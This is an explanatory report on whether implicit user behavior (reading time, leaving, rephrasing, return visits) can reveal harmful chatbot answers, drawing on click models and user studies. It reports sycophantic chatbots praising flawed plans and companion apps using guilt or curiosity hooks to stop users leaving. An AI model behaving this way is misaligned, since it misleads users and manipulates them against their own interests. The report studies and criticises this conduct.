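# Inferring whether an AI response was harmful from implicit user behavior

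## What is observed, what is wanted, and how a click model connects them

Implicit feedback is user behavior that a computer system records but that the user did not mean as a rating, such as how long they read, whether they leave, whether they rephrase their question, or whether they copy the text. Explicit feedback is a judgment given on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a report. Search engines have learned from implicit feedback for more than two decades, and companies that run AI chatbots now want to do the same, mostly to find out whether a response was good. It is harder to say whether behavior can also reveal that a response did harm.

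Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The chatbot replies in three fluent paragraphs that a few days of ibuprofen is fine for most people. She reads for 40 seconds and closes the window. The log contains only her question, the response and the 40 seconds.

The response may have answered her question. She may have found it too general, given up and called a pharmacist. She may have weak kidneys, which make the combination risky for her, and have believed what she read. Or she may have reached her bus stop. Each of these explanations fits the record equally well. More precise timing would not help much, because someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to read it differently from a right one.

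### Satisfaction, quality and harm

Part of the difficulty is that "was it a good response?" can be a question about satisfaction, quality or harm. Satisfaction is the user's judgment of the response at the time. Quality is how well an informed judge would say the response meets the request. Harm means that the response leaves the user or someone else worse off, whether or not the user notices. If the woman has weak kidneys, she may be satisfied with a response that harms her. Its quality rating would depend on what the judge knows, since someone who sees only the text might approve of it, but her doctor would not.

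Often the three agree, and then it does no damage to treat them as one. These are cases in which they come apart:

| Response | Satisfaction | Quality | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a dangerous request, such as how to make a poison | Low | Low: the request goes unmet | None |
| Flattering wrong answer, such as praise for a business plan whose sums do not add up | High | Low | Likely, to the user |
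| Correct but unwelcome answer, such as telling a student that a proof fails | Low | High | None |
| Working instructions for secretly tracking a former partner's phone | High | High | Severe, to someone outside the conversation |

The refusal may look misplaced, since many graders would give it full marks. Those graders count harm as part of quality. This is sensible when training an assistant, but it hides cases where a response rates differently on the two. The phone-tracking case is the hardest to judge from logs, because the person harmed never uses the chatbot, so the logs contain none of their behavior.

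There is decent evidence that correct responses can be unwelcome in practice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one language model, three with standing instructions on how far to agree with the user and one without. On a benchmark in which a simulated user keeps pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9 percent of the time, against 59.6 percent for the version without instructions and 8.7 percent for the most flattering version. Yet participants found the accurate version less satisfying and less respectful than any of the others. The accuracy figures come from the benchmark and the ratings from live conversations, so the study compares assistants and cannot show that a particular correct response annoyed a particular person. It also found no detectable difference in how often people changed their opinions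 or in how well they wrote afterward, which suggests that assistants can differ in how much they satisfy users without differing in how much harm they do.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that users are unlikely to notice it. If so, they will rarely complain about the harm it does. But a sycophantic assistant is not necessarily harmful. In the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), talking to a measurably sycophantic model still made people more accurate on average on questions with a right answer, so even a perfect detector of sycophancy would be a poor detector of harm.

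Satisfaction can also differ from quality because users have different tastes. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected critical remarks that users made in real conversations. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and only later objects that it should be vegan. The recipe may have been a fine answer to the original question. A language model used to sort the remarks labeled only 47.9 percent as containing something that should apply to everyone asking the same question. A human checker agreed with most of the labels in a sample.

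### The signals, and why operators want them

Five kinds of behavior come up again and again in this field:

- Dwell time is how long a user stays on a response before the next action. A long stay can mean interest or confusion, and long responses take longer to read whatever their merits.
- Abandonment is leaving without any further action, as the ibuprofen user did. Builders of voice assistants have tended to count it as a bad sign: *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) lists it among the marks of dissatisfaction, next to cancelling, talking over the assistant and starting the next request with "no". For a question with a short answer, though, leaving is also what a contented user does.
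- Rephrasing is asking for the same thing again in other words. It is probably the closest of the five to a complaint, although people also reword a request because their own first attempt was vague.
- Copying shows that the user wanted the text for something, but not for what. Someone who copies the phone-tracking instructions creates the same event in the log as someone who copies a recipe.
- Returning means using the assistant again days or weeks later. It is what a business cares about most directly, and it is slow and blunt. It may even favor flattery: in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated themselves 13 percent more likely to reuse a flattering model.

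Operators accept these ambiguities because they have little other evidence. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, 372 sampled users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6 percent. For chatbots in general, *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of users ever rate a response, and a finding that frequent requests for ratings can make people less satisfied. Behavioral signals require no extra effort from users, and servers already record many of them.

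Clicks on a dislike button are much rarer than implicit signs of displeasure. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) searched 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant and found 65 dislike clicks, compared with 10,337 cases in which the user repeated a request and 4,773 in which the user rephrased one. They also counted users who skimmed, complained outright or brushed the assistant off. All of these signs except the dislike click depend on the user sending another message, so they would miss the woman who read for 40 seconds and left, whichever explanation of her behavior is true.

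Behavior may also contain information that automatic grading misses. Many developers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares responses, as a stand-in for the informed judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested one by planting errors in good responses and having other models revise them, with and without a critical comment from a simulated user. In cases where only the revision made with the comment removed the error, the judge preferred that revision 80.9 percent of the time when a small model had done the revising, but only 54.6 percent when a larger one had. The comments ranged from a bare statement that the response was wrong to an explanation of how to fix it. Even the vaguest was an explicit complaint, so the result is stronger evidence about follow-up messages than about silent signals such as dwell time.

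### The click model

Search engines faced the same problem earlier, with clicks. A ranking algorithm learns from examples of good and bad results, which editors used to label by hand. Chapelle and Zhang (2009) explain in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* that this was expensive and that the labels became outdated, because the best results for a query like "presidential election" change from one election to the next. Clicks cost far less to collect than editors' labels and stay current.

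Clicks are also a flawed signal because people click more on what is at the top of the page. *Predicting Clicks* (Richardson, Dominowska and Ragno, 2007) cites a drop of as much as 90 percent in the chance of a click as an ad beside search results moves down the page. This is position bias, the tendency of items in prominent places to get more reactions regardless of their merit. A search engine that ranked results only by counting clicks would keep favoring whatever it had already put first.

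A click model is a probability model that explains a click by whether the user saw an item and whether the item was relevant. In its simplest form it reads:

P(click) = P(examined) × P(relevant)

P(click) is the chance that a user clicks a given item shown in a given position, which can be estimated directly from the log. P(examined) is the chance that the user looks at the item, and depends only on the position. P(relevant) is the chance that a user who has looked at the item finds it worth clicking, and depends only on the item.

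Suppose that 95 percent of users look at the top result and 25 percent look at the fifth. The top result appeals to 20 percent of those who see it, and the fifth appeals to 60 percent. The model predicts that 0.95 × 0.20 = 19 percent of users click the top result and 0.25 × 0.60 = 15 percent click the fifth, even though the fifth is three times as appealing.

The product relies on three assumptions, which Richardson and colleagues set out for ads. Users click only on ads they have seen. Once a user has seen an ad, its position no longer affects the decision to click. The chance of seeing an ad depends on its position, not on the ad itself or its neighbors. These assumptions do not always hold in real systems. In a search engine that personalizes its rankings, for instance, the items that suit a user also tend to be the ones that user sees, so *A General Framework for Pairwise Unbiased Learning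 to Rank* (2022) does not assume that being seen and being relevant are independent.

In the simple product, "relevant" also means only that a result looks relevant to the searcher, who decides whether to click from a title and a short summary before reading the page. Chapelle and Zhang call this perceived relevance and distinguish it from actual relevance, which the user discovers after clicking. Chatbot users can read the whole response before they react, but they are often in a similar position. The ibuprofen user could judge how the answer sounded but not, from the text alone, whether it was safe for her kidneys.

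Chat has few clicks to model, as Chang and colleagues point out, and users usually see one response instead of ten links. The reasoning behind click models still applies to copying, rating or complaining, because each requires the user to notice something and judge it worth a reaction. But the equation has no term for harm, so estimating harm this way requires adding one and specifying how harm affects what users do.

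### The statistical vocabulary

Propensity is the probability that an item is seen, shown or reacted to. If nine in ten shoppers notice the jam at eye level and one in ten notices the jam by the floor, the shelves' propensities are 0.9 and 0.1. Equal sales would then mean that shoppers who notice the jam by the floor are much more likely to buy it. One standard remedy corrects for this difference in propensity by weighting each reaction by one divided by its propensity.

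A confounder is a factor that influences both the response and the user's behavior, creating a misleading association between them. For example, patients of specialists may die sooner than patients of family doctors because the sickest people get sent to specialists. Nam and colleagues warn that a developer's personality or stress affects the tone of their messages. Stress becomes a confounder if it also changes the response, for example because stressed developers write hurried, vague requests and get worse answers. The assistant would then appear to have caused irritation that the user already felt before it replied.

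Selection bias is distortion that arises because people who react differ from those who do not. Restaurant reviews, for example, come disproportionately from people who had a wonderful or dreadful evening. Researchers can introduce the same kind of distortion when they prepare their data. Hong and colleagues analyzed sessions from users who had opted in, and an automatic filter removed sexual, violent and otherwise harmful content before the behavioral signals were computed. Such filtering is defensible for a benchmark of user experience, but it leaves the data nearly useless for learning how people behave after the most plainly harmful responses.

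A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that has to be inferred, as a parent infers an infection from a child's temperature. Examination and relevance are latent in the click model, and so is harm in a chat log. The name a researcher gives a latent variable is itself an assumption. *Rethinking Click Models in Light of Carousel Interfaces* (Kang, de Rijke and colleagues, 2025) compares two accounts of why people click on top results. In one, users seldom look further down. In the other, they look at everything but trust the engine's ranking, so a high position makes an item more convincing. Both accounts multiply a number for the position by a number for the item, so they are the same model of clicks.

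A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it fits the distribution of the data. If several values fit, collecting more of the same data won't help. A café bill of 12 dollars does not identify the price of a coffee, since it could be for three coffees at 4 dollars or two at 6 dollars. The click model can have the same problem. Chapelle and Zhang note that if every result always stayed in one position, the split between position and relevance would be ill-defined.

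Inferring harm has this problem too. Even if users complained exactly when they noticed that a response had harmed them, the share of responses that drew a complaint would be the share that were harmful multiplied by the chance that a user noticed the harm. A complaint rate of 0.1 percent could equally mean that 1 percent of responses are harmful and users notice 10 percent of those, or that 10 percent are harmful and users notice 1 percent of those. More conversations would make the estimate of the complaint rate more precise, but would not help an operator choose between these possibilities. For that, the operator must learn from another source how often users notice harm, or assume a rate.

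## Reading time: a study of people reading chatbot answers

Search engines began using dwell time because clicks alone were misleading. A searcher may click on a promising title, see at once that the page is useless and go back, but the log still contains a click. A searcher who stays probably found the page useful. In *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (2005), Fox, Karnawat and colleagues used a browser plug-in to collect people's satisfaction ratings while they searched, and compared the ratings with their behavior. Search researchers took from this work the rule of thumb that a click counts as satisfied if the searcher stays on the page for at least 30 seconds.

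### Why 30 seconds was not enough

A single threshold misjudges some page visits. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) gives two examples from a search log that the 30-second rule misclassifies. Someone who looked up "abdominal aortic aneurysm" spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page without finding it satisfactory. Someone who wanted to know what to serve with chicken parm was satisfied after 19 seconds.

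To see how the threshold should change, Kim and colleagues took 91,000 clicks, half of which came just before the searcher reworded the query, which they treated as a sign of dissatisfaction. They grouped the clicks by topic, type of query and reading difficulty, then fitted one curve to the dwell times of satisfied clicks in each group and another to those of dissatisfied clicks. The curves crossed at around 160 seconds for easy pages, 175 for moderate ones and more than 200 for difficult ones, and visits longer than that looked more like satisfied ones. On pages of moderate difficulty, the curve for dissatisfied clicks peaked at about 30 seconds, so the rule-of-thumb threshold was roughly where dissatisfied visits were most common. Another model predicted the two curves for new pages from features such as length and topic.

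Replacing the 30-second threshold with 160 seconds would still be a mistake, because this sample was built so that half its clicks were dissatisfied. In an ordinary sample, outside judges considered 82.8 percent of clicks satisfying. When most clicks are satisfied, a visit becomes more likely satisfied than not well before the curves cross. The finding that the threshold depends on the page is more durable.

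Dwell time was also a weak predictor by itself. On 3,204 clicks that judges had labeled, half of them as satisfied, it predicted the label correctly 56.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding features that described typical dwell times for that kind of page raised this to 70.0 percent. But five of the eleven new features don't depend on how long the searcher stayed, so part of the improvement comes from information about the page rather than better interpretation of the time. A model that used information about the query and the page but not the dwell time reached 73.7 percent, and adding the raw number of seconds made no significant difference. Accuracy rose to about 81 percent only with the calibrated features.

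Some companies still treat long reading times as a sign of success. *SkillChain* (2026) describes a shopping assistant whose developers test changes on live users. They count both a longer average dwell time and a larger share of users scrolling to the end of the response as improvements.

### Recording people as they read

A chatbot log records even less of what a user does than a search log, since the user usually stays in one window and might be reading, thinking or away from the screen. To find out what users are doing, Chang and colleagues, whose work on rarely used rating buttons came up earlier, built a dataset called IFLLM (Implicit Feedback for Large Language Models). They recruited 83 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and dropped 24 of them after checking their gaze records and written summaries. The remaining 59 supplied 1,336 questions.

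Each worker chose a topic from a list of Wikipedia titles, asked at least three questions about it, and read answers either from one language model or from two side by side. Every tenth of a second, the website recorded, down to the character, where the mouse was and where the worker seemed to be looking, based on the webcam. After each answer, the workers gave a score from 1 to 5 and said whether they preferred the left or right answer or, if there was only one, whether they preferred it to the previous answer.

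Chang and colleagues turned each recording into a list of features. One was the time the worker spent on each answer, measured with and without the periods when the worker was probably typing or rating. Others included the furthest character the worker reached and the average reading position in each of 20 equal slices of time. The researchers computed nearly all of these features twice, once for gaze and once for the mouse, and added the lengths of the question and the answers.

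A random forest then predicted which of two answers the worker preferred. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the worker spent more than a certain time on the left answer. Chang and colleagues trained the forest on four-fifths of the 695 side-by-side comparisons and tested it on the remaining fifth, then repeated this with a different fifth held out each time until they had tested it on every comparison.

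| Information used | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Text only, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without training on the task | 53.0% |
| Text only, trained ModernBERT (a small language model) | 55.5% |
| Gaze features and text lengths | 60.9% |
| Mouse features and text lengths | 62.7% |
| Gaze, mouse and text lengths | 64.2% |

The rise from about 55 to 64 percent is probably somewhat too large. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the comparisons, including the ones they later used as tests, so some information about the right answers leaked into the model. A forest that used every feature got 60.7 percent. That is still better than the text-only models, so reading behavior seems to carry information about preference beyond what the text provides.

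The more serious limitation is that most chatbot users see one answer at a time. The forest explained only about 5 percent of the variation in the 1-to-5 scores of single answers. Workers rarely changed their score within a session, which left little to predict. Their ratings differed more when they compared each answer with the previous one, but they preferred the newer answer 70 percent of the time, regardless of its quality.

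### From predictions to training

Chang and colleagues also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. They used a variant of direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to produce the rejected one. GPT-4.1-mini then scored the models' answers from before and after training on a 10-point scale.

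Training on the text-only predictions raised the average score by 0.12 points. Training on the predictions that used mouse data raised it by 0.35, but the gain fell to 0.19 when the researchers added gaze, even though gaze had made the predictions more accurate. They suspect that the models learned from noise in the webcam data. Surprisingly, training on the workers' own stated preferences raised the score by only 0.11, less than training on predictions of those preferences. Chang and colleagues say this is because the forest's predictions, unlike the workers' choices, came with a degree of certainty, which let the training concentrate on clear cases.

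The result supports using mouse data as a training signal, but the best gain, as scored by a language model, is about a third of a point. In a small human check of 30 questions, raters searched the web for a claim from each answer before scoring it. Training on mouse and gaze data together made the answers more relevant, according to the raters. The answers also scored slightly higher for factual accuracy, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. This matters for inferring harm because a model's answers can become more relevant and more pleasant to read without becoming any safer to believe.

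### What reading time depends on besides merit

The workers reached the end of short answers quickly and then went back over them, but with long answers they spent more of their time near the beginning. People have to scroll through a long answer, so the mouse follows their eyes fairly closely, but they can read a short one with the mouse resting anywhere. The random forest therefore relied more on gaze for short answers. Mouse data is probably useful partly because it captures scrolling.

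The workers also read the left answer faster than the right one. On the right they concentrated on the opening words, while on the left they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the lines below. Ten seconds on the left answer therefore does not mean the same as ten seconds on the right. This is a form of position bias, which search engines already correct for.

Workers also had different reading habits. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read at all. Web searchers differ in similar ways. *Personalized Models of Search Satisfaction* found that satisfied searchers behave differently from one another, and that models fitted to individuals or groups predicted satisfaction better than one model for everybody.

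Whether people spend more time on better or worse answers can depend on whether time is measured in total or per word. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, used a laboratory eye tracker to record 24 people reading pairs of chatbot answers. The preferred answers were longer, but people spent more time per word on the rejected ones. Word length cannot explain this difference, because the preferred answers had longer words, which take longer to read. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. A reader could easily spend more total time on the better answer while struggling more with each sentence of the worse one, and a log of total dwell time would not show that struggle.

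Where people look may be better evidence of harm than how long they stay. Suppose the answer about ibuprofen had ended with a warning for people with weak kidneys. Forty seconds would be enough to read it, but if the user spent most of that time on the first paragraph, she may never have seen the warning. A record of scrolling or mouse position could show whether the warning was on the screen, but not whether she understood it or acted on it. Such a record would be evidence of what the click model calls examination, which otherwise has to be inferred.

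The design of IFLLM limits how far these findings apply to ordinary use. Workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, which discouraged the quick exits that made dwell time useful in search and may have added idle time. They were paid and had no personal stake in the answers. The researchers chose topics that people had heard of but did not know well, and answers from capable models that usually had no errors obvious to such readers. A worker who preferred a fluent but false answer would have had little chance of discovering the error, and the dataset would record that answer as the better one.

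### Timing over a whole conversation

A chatbot operator could also look at how an entire conversation unfolds. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) did this in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, using a system called TRACE. Participants held about 2,100 conversations with an assistant, described what they had wanted from each, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. TRACE converts every turn into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It uses the distances between embeddings to measure how much the assistant repeats itself, how abruptly the subject changes and how far the conversation strays from the user's goal. It also uses timings, such as the usual pause between turns.

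Gooding and Grefenstette tested whether a random forest could predict which of two conversations had the higher rating, using conversations from people who were not in its training data. With the TRACE signals, it was right 68.2 percent of the time. A language model given the full transcripts was right 70.0 percent of the time, which is not a significant difference. Combining the two raised accuracy to 80.2 percent. The combination did so much better because the two made different mistakes, disagreeing on 38.7 percent of the pairs.

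This result is stronger than IFLLM's, but it isn't really evidence that one can ignore the content. The forest never receives the words, but the embeddings are computed from them, so a repeated apology or a change of subject affects the distances between embeddings. Several of the signals also need the user's description of the goal, which ordinary chat logs do not contain. The 68.2 percent is for all the signals together, so we can't tell from it how well timing would do alone.

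The study's finding about timing resembles the older one about web pages. Satisfaction was highest when the pauses between turns fell in a middle range. This relationship was clear for learning and troubleshooting. Gooding and Grefenstette found no significant relationship for brainstorming, though they had only 176 such conversations. An operator who compared pauses across tasks without allowing for this could mistake a difference between tasks for a difference in how well the assistant did.

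### What a long read can mean

A long reading time can mean that the reader is interested, which is the assumption behind the 30-second rule. It can also mean confusion, as the extra time per word on rejected answers suggests. The reader may be checking the answer against something else, or may be absorbed in something false. In an experiment on AI advice, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people who took longer after seeing a recommendation changed their beliefs more. The paper cautions that the extra time may not have caused the larger changes, because deciding how far to change one's mind itself takes time. Either way, someone may be accepting a claim during a long pause, whether or not it is true. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants took much longer to decide after extremely persuasive explanations, but their decisions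 were no more accurate overall.

A short reading time is also ambiguous. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) concluded that people who looked at an AI's explanation for only a few seconds had taken the task seriously, although it initially assumed they had not.

Neither IFLLM nor TRACE has harm labels. IFLLM's workers stated which answer they preferred, and TRACE's participants stated how satisfied they were, so a model trained on either dataset learns to predict approval. Such a model should score a harmful answer highly if readers like it, and a more accurate model would do so more reliably.

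To study how readers treat bad answers, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used answers that were known to be bad. The study gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment, each with fixed requirements. Each person saw one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one, for instance by recommending a lock that could not be installed within the required week. Anyone could find the errors by comparing the answer with the list of requirements, but in a pilot with 21 people, only six identified a broken requirement and only one identified a factual error.

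Half of the participants first answered two clarifying questions from the assistant about their preferences. They were more satisfied than the other participants, spent less time reviewing the assistant's answers and more often accepted them unchanged, including the flawed ones. The answers were also better tailored to them, which may be why they felt less need to read closely. These conversations would have looked worse by dwell time and better by satisfaction ratings, but neither measure would have shown that participants were accepting more of the errors.

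## Leaving: when the end of a session means success

Search engineers long treated leaving a results page without a click as a failure, because someone who saw a useful result would presumably have opened it. That reasoning weakened once search engines began showing weather forecasts, exchange rates and phone numbers on the results page. Someone who searches for "1 USD in GBP" and sees the rate has no reason to click. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) uses the term "good abandonment" for leaving because the results page has already met the user's need.

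### Telling good departures from bad ones

To estimate how common good abandonment was, Li and colleagues at Google studied queries from the company's 2008 logs with no click or further query in the next 24 hours. They drew six samples of 400 to 1,000 queries, covering phones and PCs in the United States, Japan and China. The logs did not show what the users wanted, so the researchers read each query and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered it. A currency conversion qualified, but a search for free ringtones did not, because that user wants a download. The share that qualified ranged from 19.0 percent for Japanese PCs to 54.8 percent for American phones.

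These shares are upper bounds, because the real page may not have contained the answer. The researchers checked Google's actual pages and found that they clearly or possibly met the need for 56 percent of the qualifying PC queries and 70 percent of the qualifying phone queries. They did not ask any users. A judge who looks for an answer on the page will also count a wrong answer as meeting the need, unless the judge knows it is wrong.

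*Leaving So Soon?* (2012) asked users why they left, both in a survey about past searches and at the moment of leaving. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five departures had nothing to do with satisfaction. Labeling such a departure either good or bad would be wrong, as it would for the ibuprofen user who left because she reached her bus stop.

Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, tried to distinguish users who left satisfied from those who left dissatisfied by what they did on their phones. Sixty participants looked up facts, such as a recent sports score, and rated their satisfaction. A random forest classified 461 queries without clicks and was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for calling every departure bad. On a larger set of real queries labeled by paid judges, it was right 68 percent of the time,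 compared with 55 percent.

Total time on the page did not correlate significantly with satisfaction in either dataset. Time spent with a direct answer in view correlated weakly with satisfaction, while swiping and a larger visible share of ordinary results correlated weakly with dissatisfaction. Among the 60 participants, the strongest correlation was with whether the user reworded the query, but this is partly an artifact. The researchers had labeled every query before a participant's last one as unsatisfying, so a reworded query counted as a failure by definition.

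Williams and colleagues could raise the accuracy to 78 percent by adding features such as whether the page contained a weather answer. They left these out of their main models because a search engine could then improve its score by showing every user a weather answer.

In a more recent Microsoft study, *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges reviewed search sessions, including video recordings. They considered 53.2 percent of 1,895 queries without clicks successful, in a sample that deliberately included many difficult sessions. A model that used scrolling, timing and rewording reached a balanced accuracy of 68 percent on these queries. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures classified correctly, so guessing scores 50 percent. The 2016 results for judge-labeled queries also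 work out at 68 percent by this measure. The datasets differ, but the problem does not seem to have become much easier in ten years.

Hwang and colleagues' judges inferred success from the recorded session, without asking the searcher. Language models that label search logs have the same limitation, and better models would not remove it. *Beyond the Click* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2026) describes a system that labels a direct answer on the results page as success, and a session that ends after several rewordings of the query without a click as giving up. Its labels matched those of human experts 92.4 percent of the time, but the experts were also interpreting other people's records.

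### AI summaries and the missing click

In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, AI-written summaries that usually appear above the search results. They extended direct answers from facts like exchange rates to questions like whether a drug is safe, where an error is harder to spot and may matter more.

The best-known evidence on how people react is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and reran their 68,879 distinct Google searches in April, and about 18 percent produced a summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1 percent of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 percent of visits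 to pages without one. Pew counted a session as ended when someone left the browser for at least five seconds, which would include a person who left to phone a pharmacist.

Summaries appear more often for long queries and questions, so the comparison could partly reflect what people were searching for. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) later reanalyzed the same data, adjusting for query length and wording and for differences between people. The gaps in clicking and leaving remained, though the researchers note that such data cannot show that the summaries caused them.

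*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on how AI Overviews affect clicks to outside websites. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Another group saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose overview was hidden. The share of these searches without such a click was 72 percent when the overview was shown and 54 percent when it was hidden. On searches that triggered no overview, the groups behaved alike, as expected. Agarwal and Sen later revised the fall in clicks from 38 to 39.8 percent.

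The experiment shows that overviews cause people to click less, but not whether those people got what they needed. The two groups gave nearly identical ratings for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it, and more than 95 percent of them had noticed no change or were unsure. A third group, whom the extension sent to Google's conversational AI Mode, clicked even less and rated their searches worse. Many of them dropped out or got around the extension, so that comparison is only suggestive, but satisfaction can apparently either stay the same or fall when people click less.

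Fewer clicks can also follow either a right or a wrong answer. Suppose summaries are wrong on 5 percent of searches and readers believe every summary. If 72 percent of readers leave without clicking whether the summary is right or wrong, then 5 percent of those departures follow a wrong answer. That is the same share as among all searches, so a departure gives no information about whether the answer was right.

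If readers instead noticed half of the errors and always clicked to check, only about 2.6 percent of departures would follow a wrong answer, so a departure would be weak evidence that the answer was right. But we can't tell from departures, or from complaints, how many errors go unnoticed.

Readers may well miss many errors in AI summaries. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit of searches about baby care and pregnancy, which found that AI Overviews gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites a large experiment in which reference links made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were incorrect or invented. Pew's participants rarely opened a cited source, so links can make readers trust a summary even if few of them check the links.

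### When staying is the bad sign

Staying in a session can mean that something has gone wrong. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied chatbots that companies market as friends or romantic partners. Their users often say goodbye before leaving, which gives the chatbot a chance to respond.

The researchers first tested six apps, using a language model to play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies to the goodbyes. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of these replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never did this.

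To test whether the pressure worked, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The chatbot answered each goodbye with a randomly chosen type of reply, and the person could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

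| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Claiming to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

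The hint kept people writing out of curiosity, not enjoyment, and the other replies mostly provoked anger or a polite attempt to leave. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations where people kept writing after a manipulative reply, they said again that they wanted to leave. When De Freitas and colleagues repeated the test of the hint with 1,160 people, it again kept them longer, with no detectable difference in enjoyment.

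An extra 82 seconds is not much time to lose, and the experiments did not test for lasting damage. But the random assignment shows that the manipulation caused the longer sessions. An operator who counted session length as success would therefore favor the manipulative replies over the neutral one, and the hint most of all.

### Do return visits settle it?

In August 2025, after withdrawing an overly agreeable version of its model, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cared more about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for" than about time spent or clicks. It added that less time in the product is often a sign of success, but did not explain how it would tell a user who has finished from one who has given up. OpenAI says it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

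Baidu, the Chinese search company, also measures success partly by return visits. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) reports a test of an AI search system on 1 percent of Baidu's traffic. Daily users rose by 1.85 percent and dwell time by 0.52 percent, and users changed their queries 1.45 percent less often. The paper presents all three changes as improvements, although by OpenAI's reasoning the longer dwell time could be a bad sign.

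Return visits provide some further evidence of whether a session succeeded. A user who gave up in frustration is probably less likely to come back than one who left content, and the replies that people found most coercive also raised their intention to quit. Hwang and colleagues compared their measure of search success with the number of sessions per user in 12 randomized experiments. The two moved in the same direction in seven, disagreed in one and gave no clear result in four. They agreed in six of the seven experiments that changed how results were ranked or presented, but in only one of the other five.

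This support is weaker than it may seem, because the researchers chose experiments in which sessions per user had changed significantly. It often doesn't change, and across about 4,000 other experiments, their success measure detected a change about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user did. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, hiding the overviews changed how people clicked but had no detectable effect on how often they searched. Two weeks may be too short to change a habit as established as using Google.

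A larger problem is that people decide whether to return based on what they noticed. In the table above, the hint kept people longest but did not raise their intention to quit. The app was imaginary, so actual quitting might differ, but the result fits the earlier finding that people expected to reuse a flattering model more. The ibuprofen user who believed a dangerous answer has no reason to avoid the chatbot until she becomes ill, and may have none even then if she doesn't connect the illness with the advice.

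Return visits are also ambiguous, because a user may come back repeatedly while a problem persists and have nothing more to ask once it is solved for good. Businesses usually assume that good experiences bring people back. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) builds this assumption into a model of advertising in chatbots, in which every ad-free response that a user engages with makes that user more likely to stay. The model has no separate term for whether the response was true, so a convincing error would increase retention in the model as much as a correct answer.

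### What would make a departure informative

The simplest addition is to ask people why they are leaving, as *Leaving So Soon?* did. Their answers can separate those who finished from those who gave up or ran out of time, but can't reveal an error that the user believes. Asking a week later is more likely to reveal one, especially if the question is about what the user did rather than whether the answer was helpful. The ibuprofen user could report whether she took the tablets and whether she has a kidney condition.

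A later outcome, such as a blood test result, would be stronger evidence because it does not depend on what she believed. But a chatbot operator rarely has access to medical records, and a bad result would not show that the answer caused it, since her kidneys might have deteriorated anyway.

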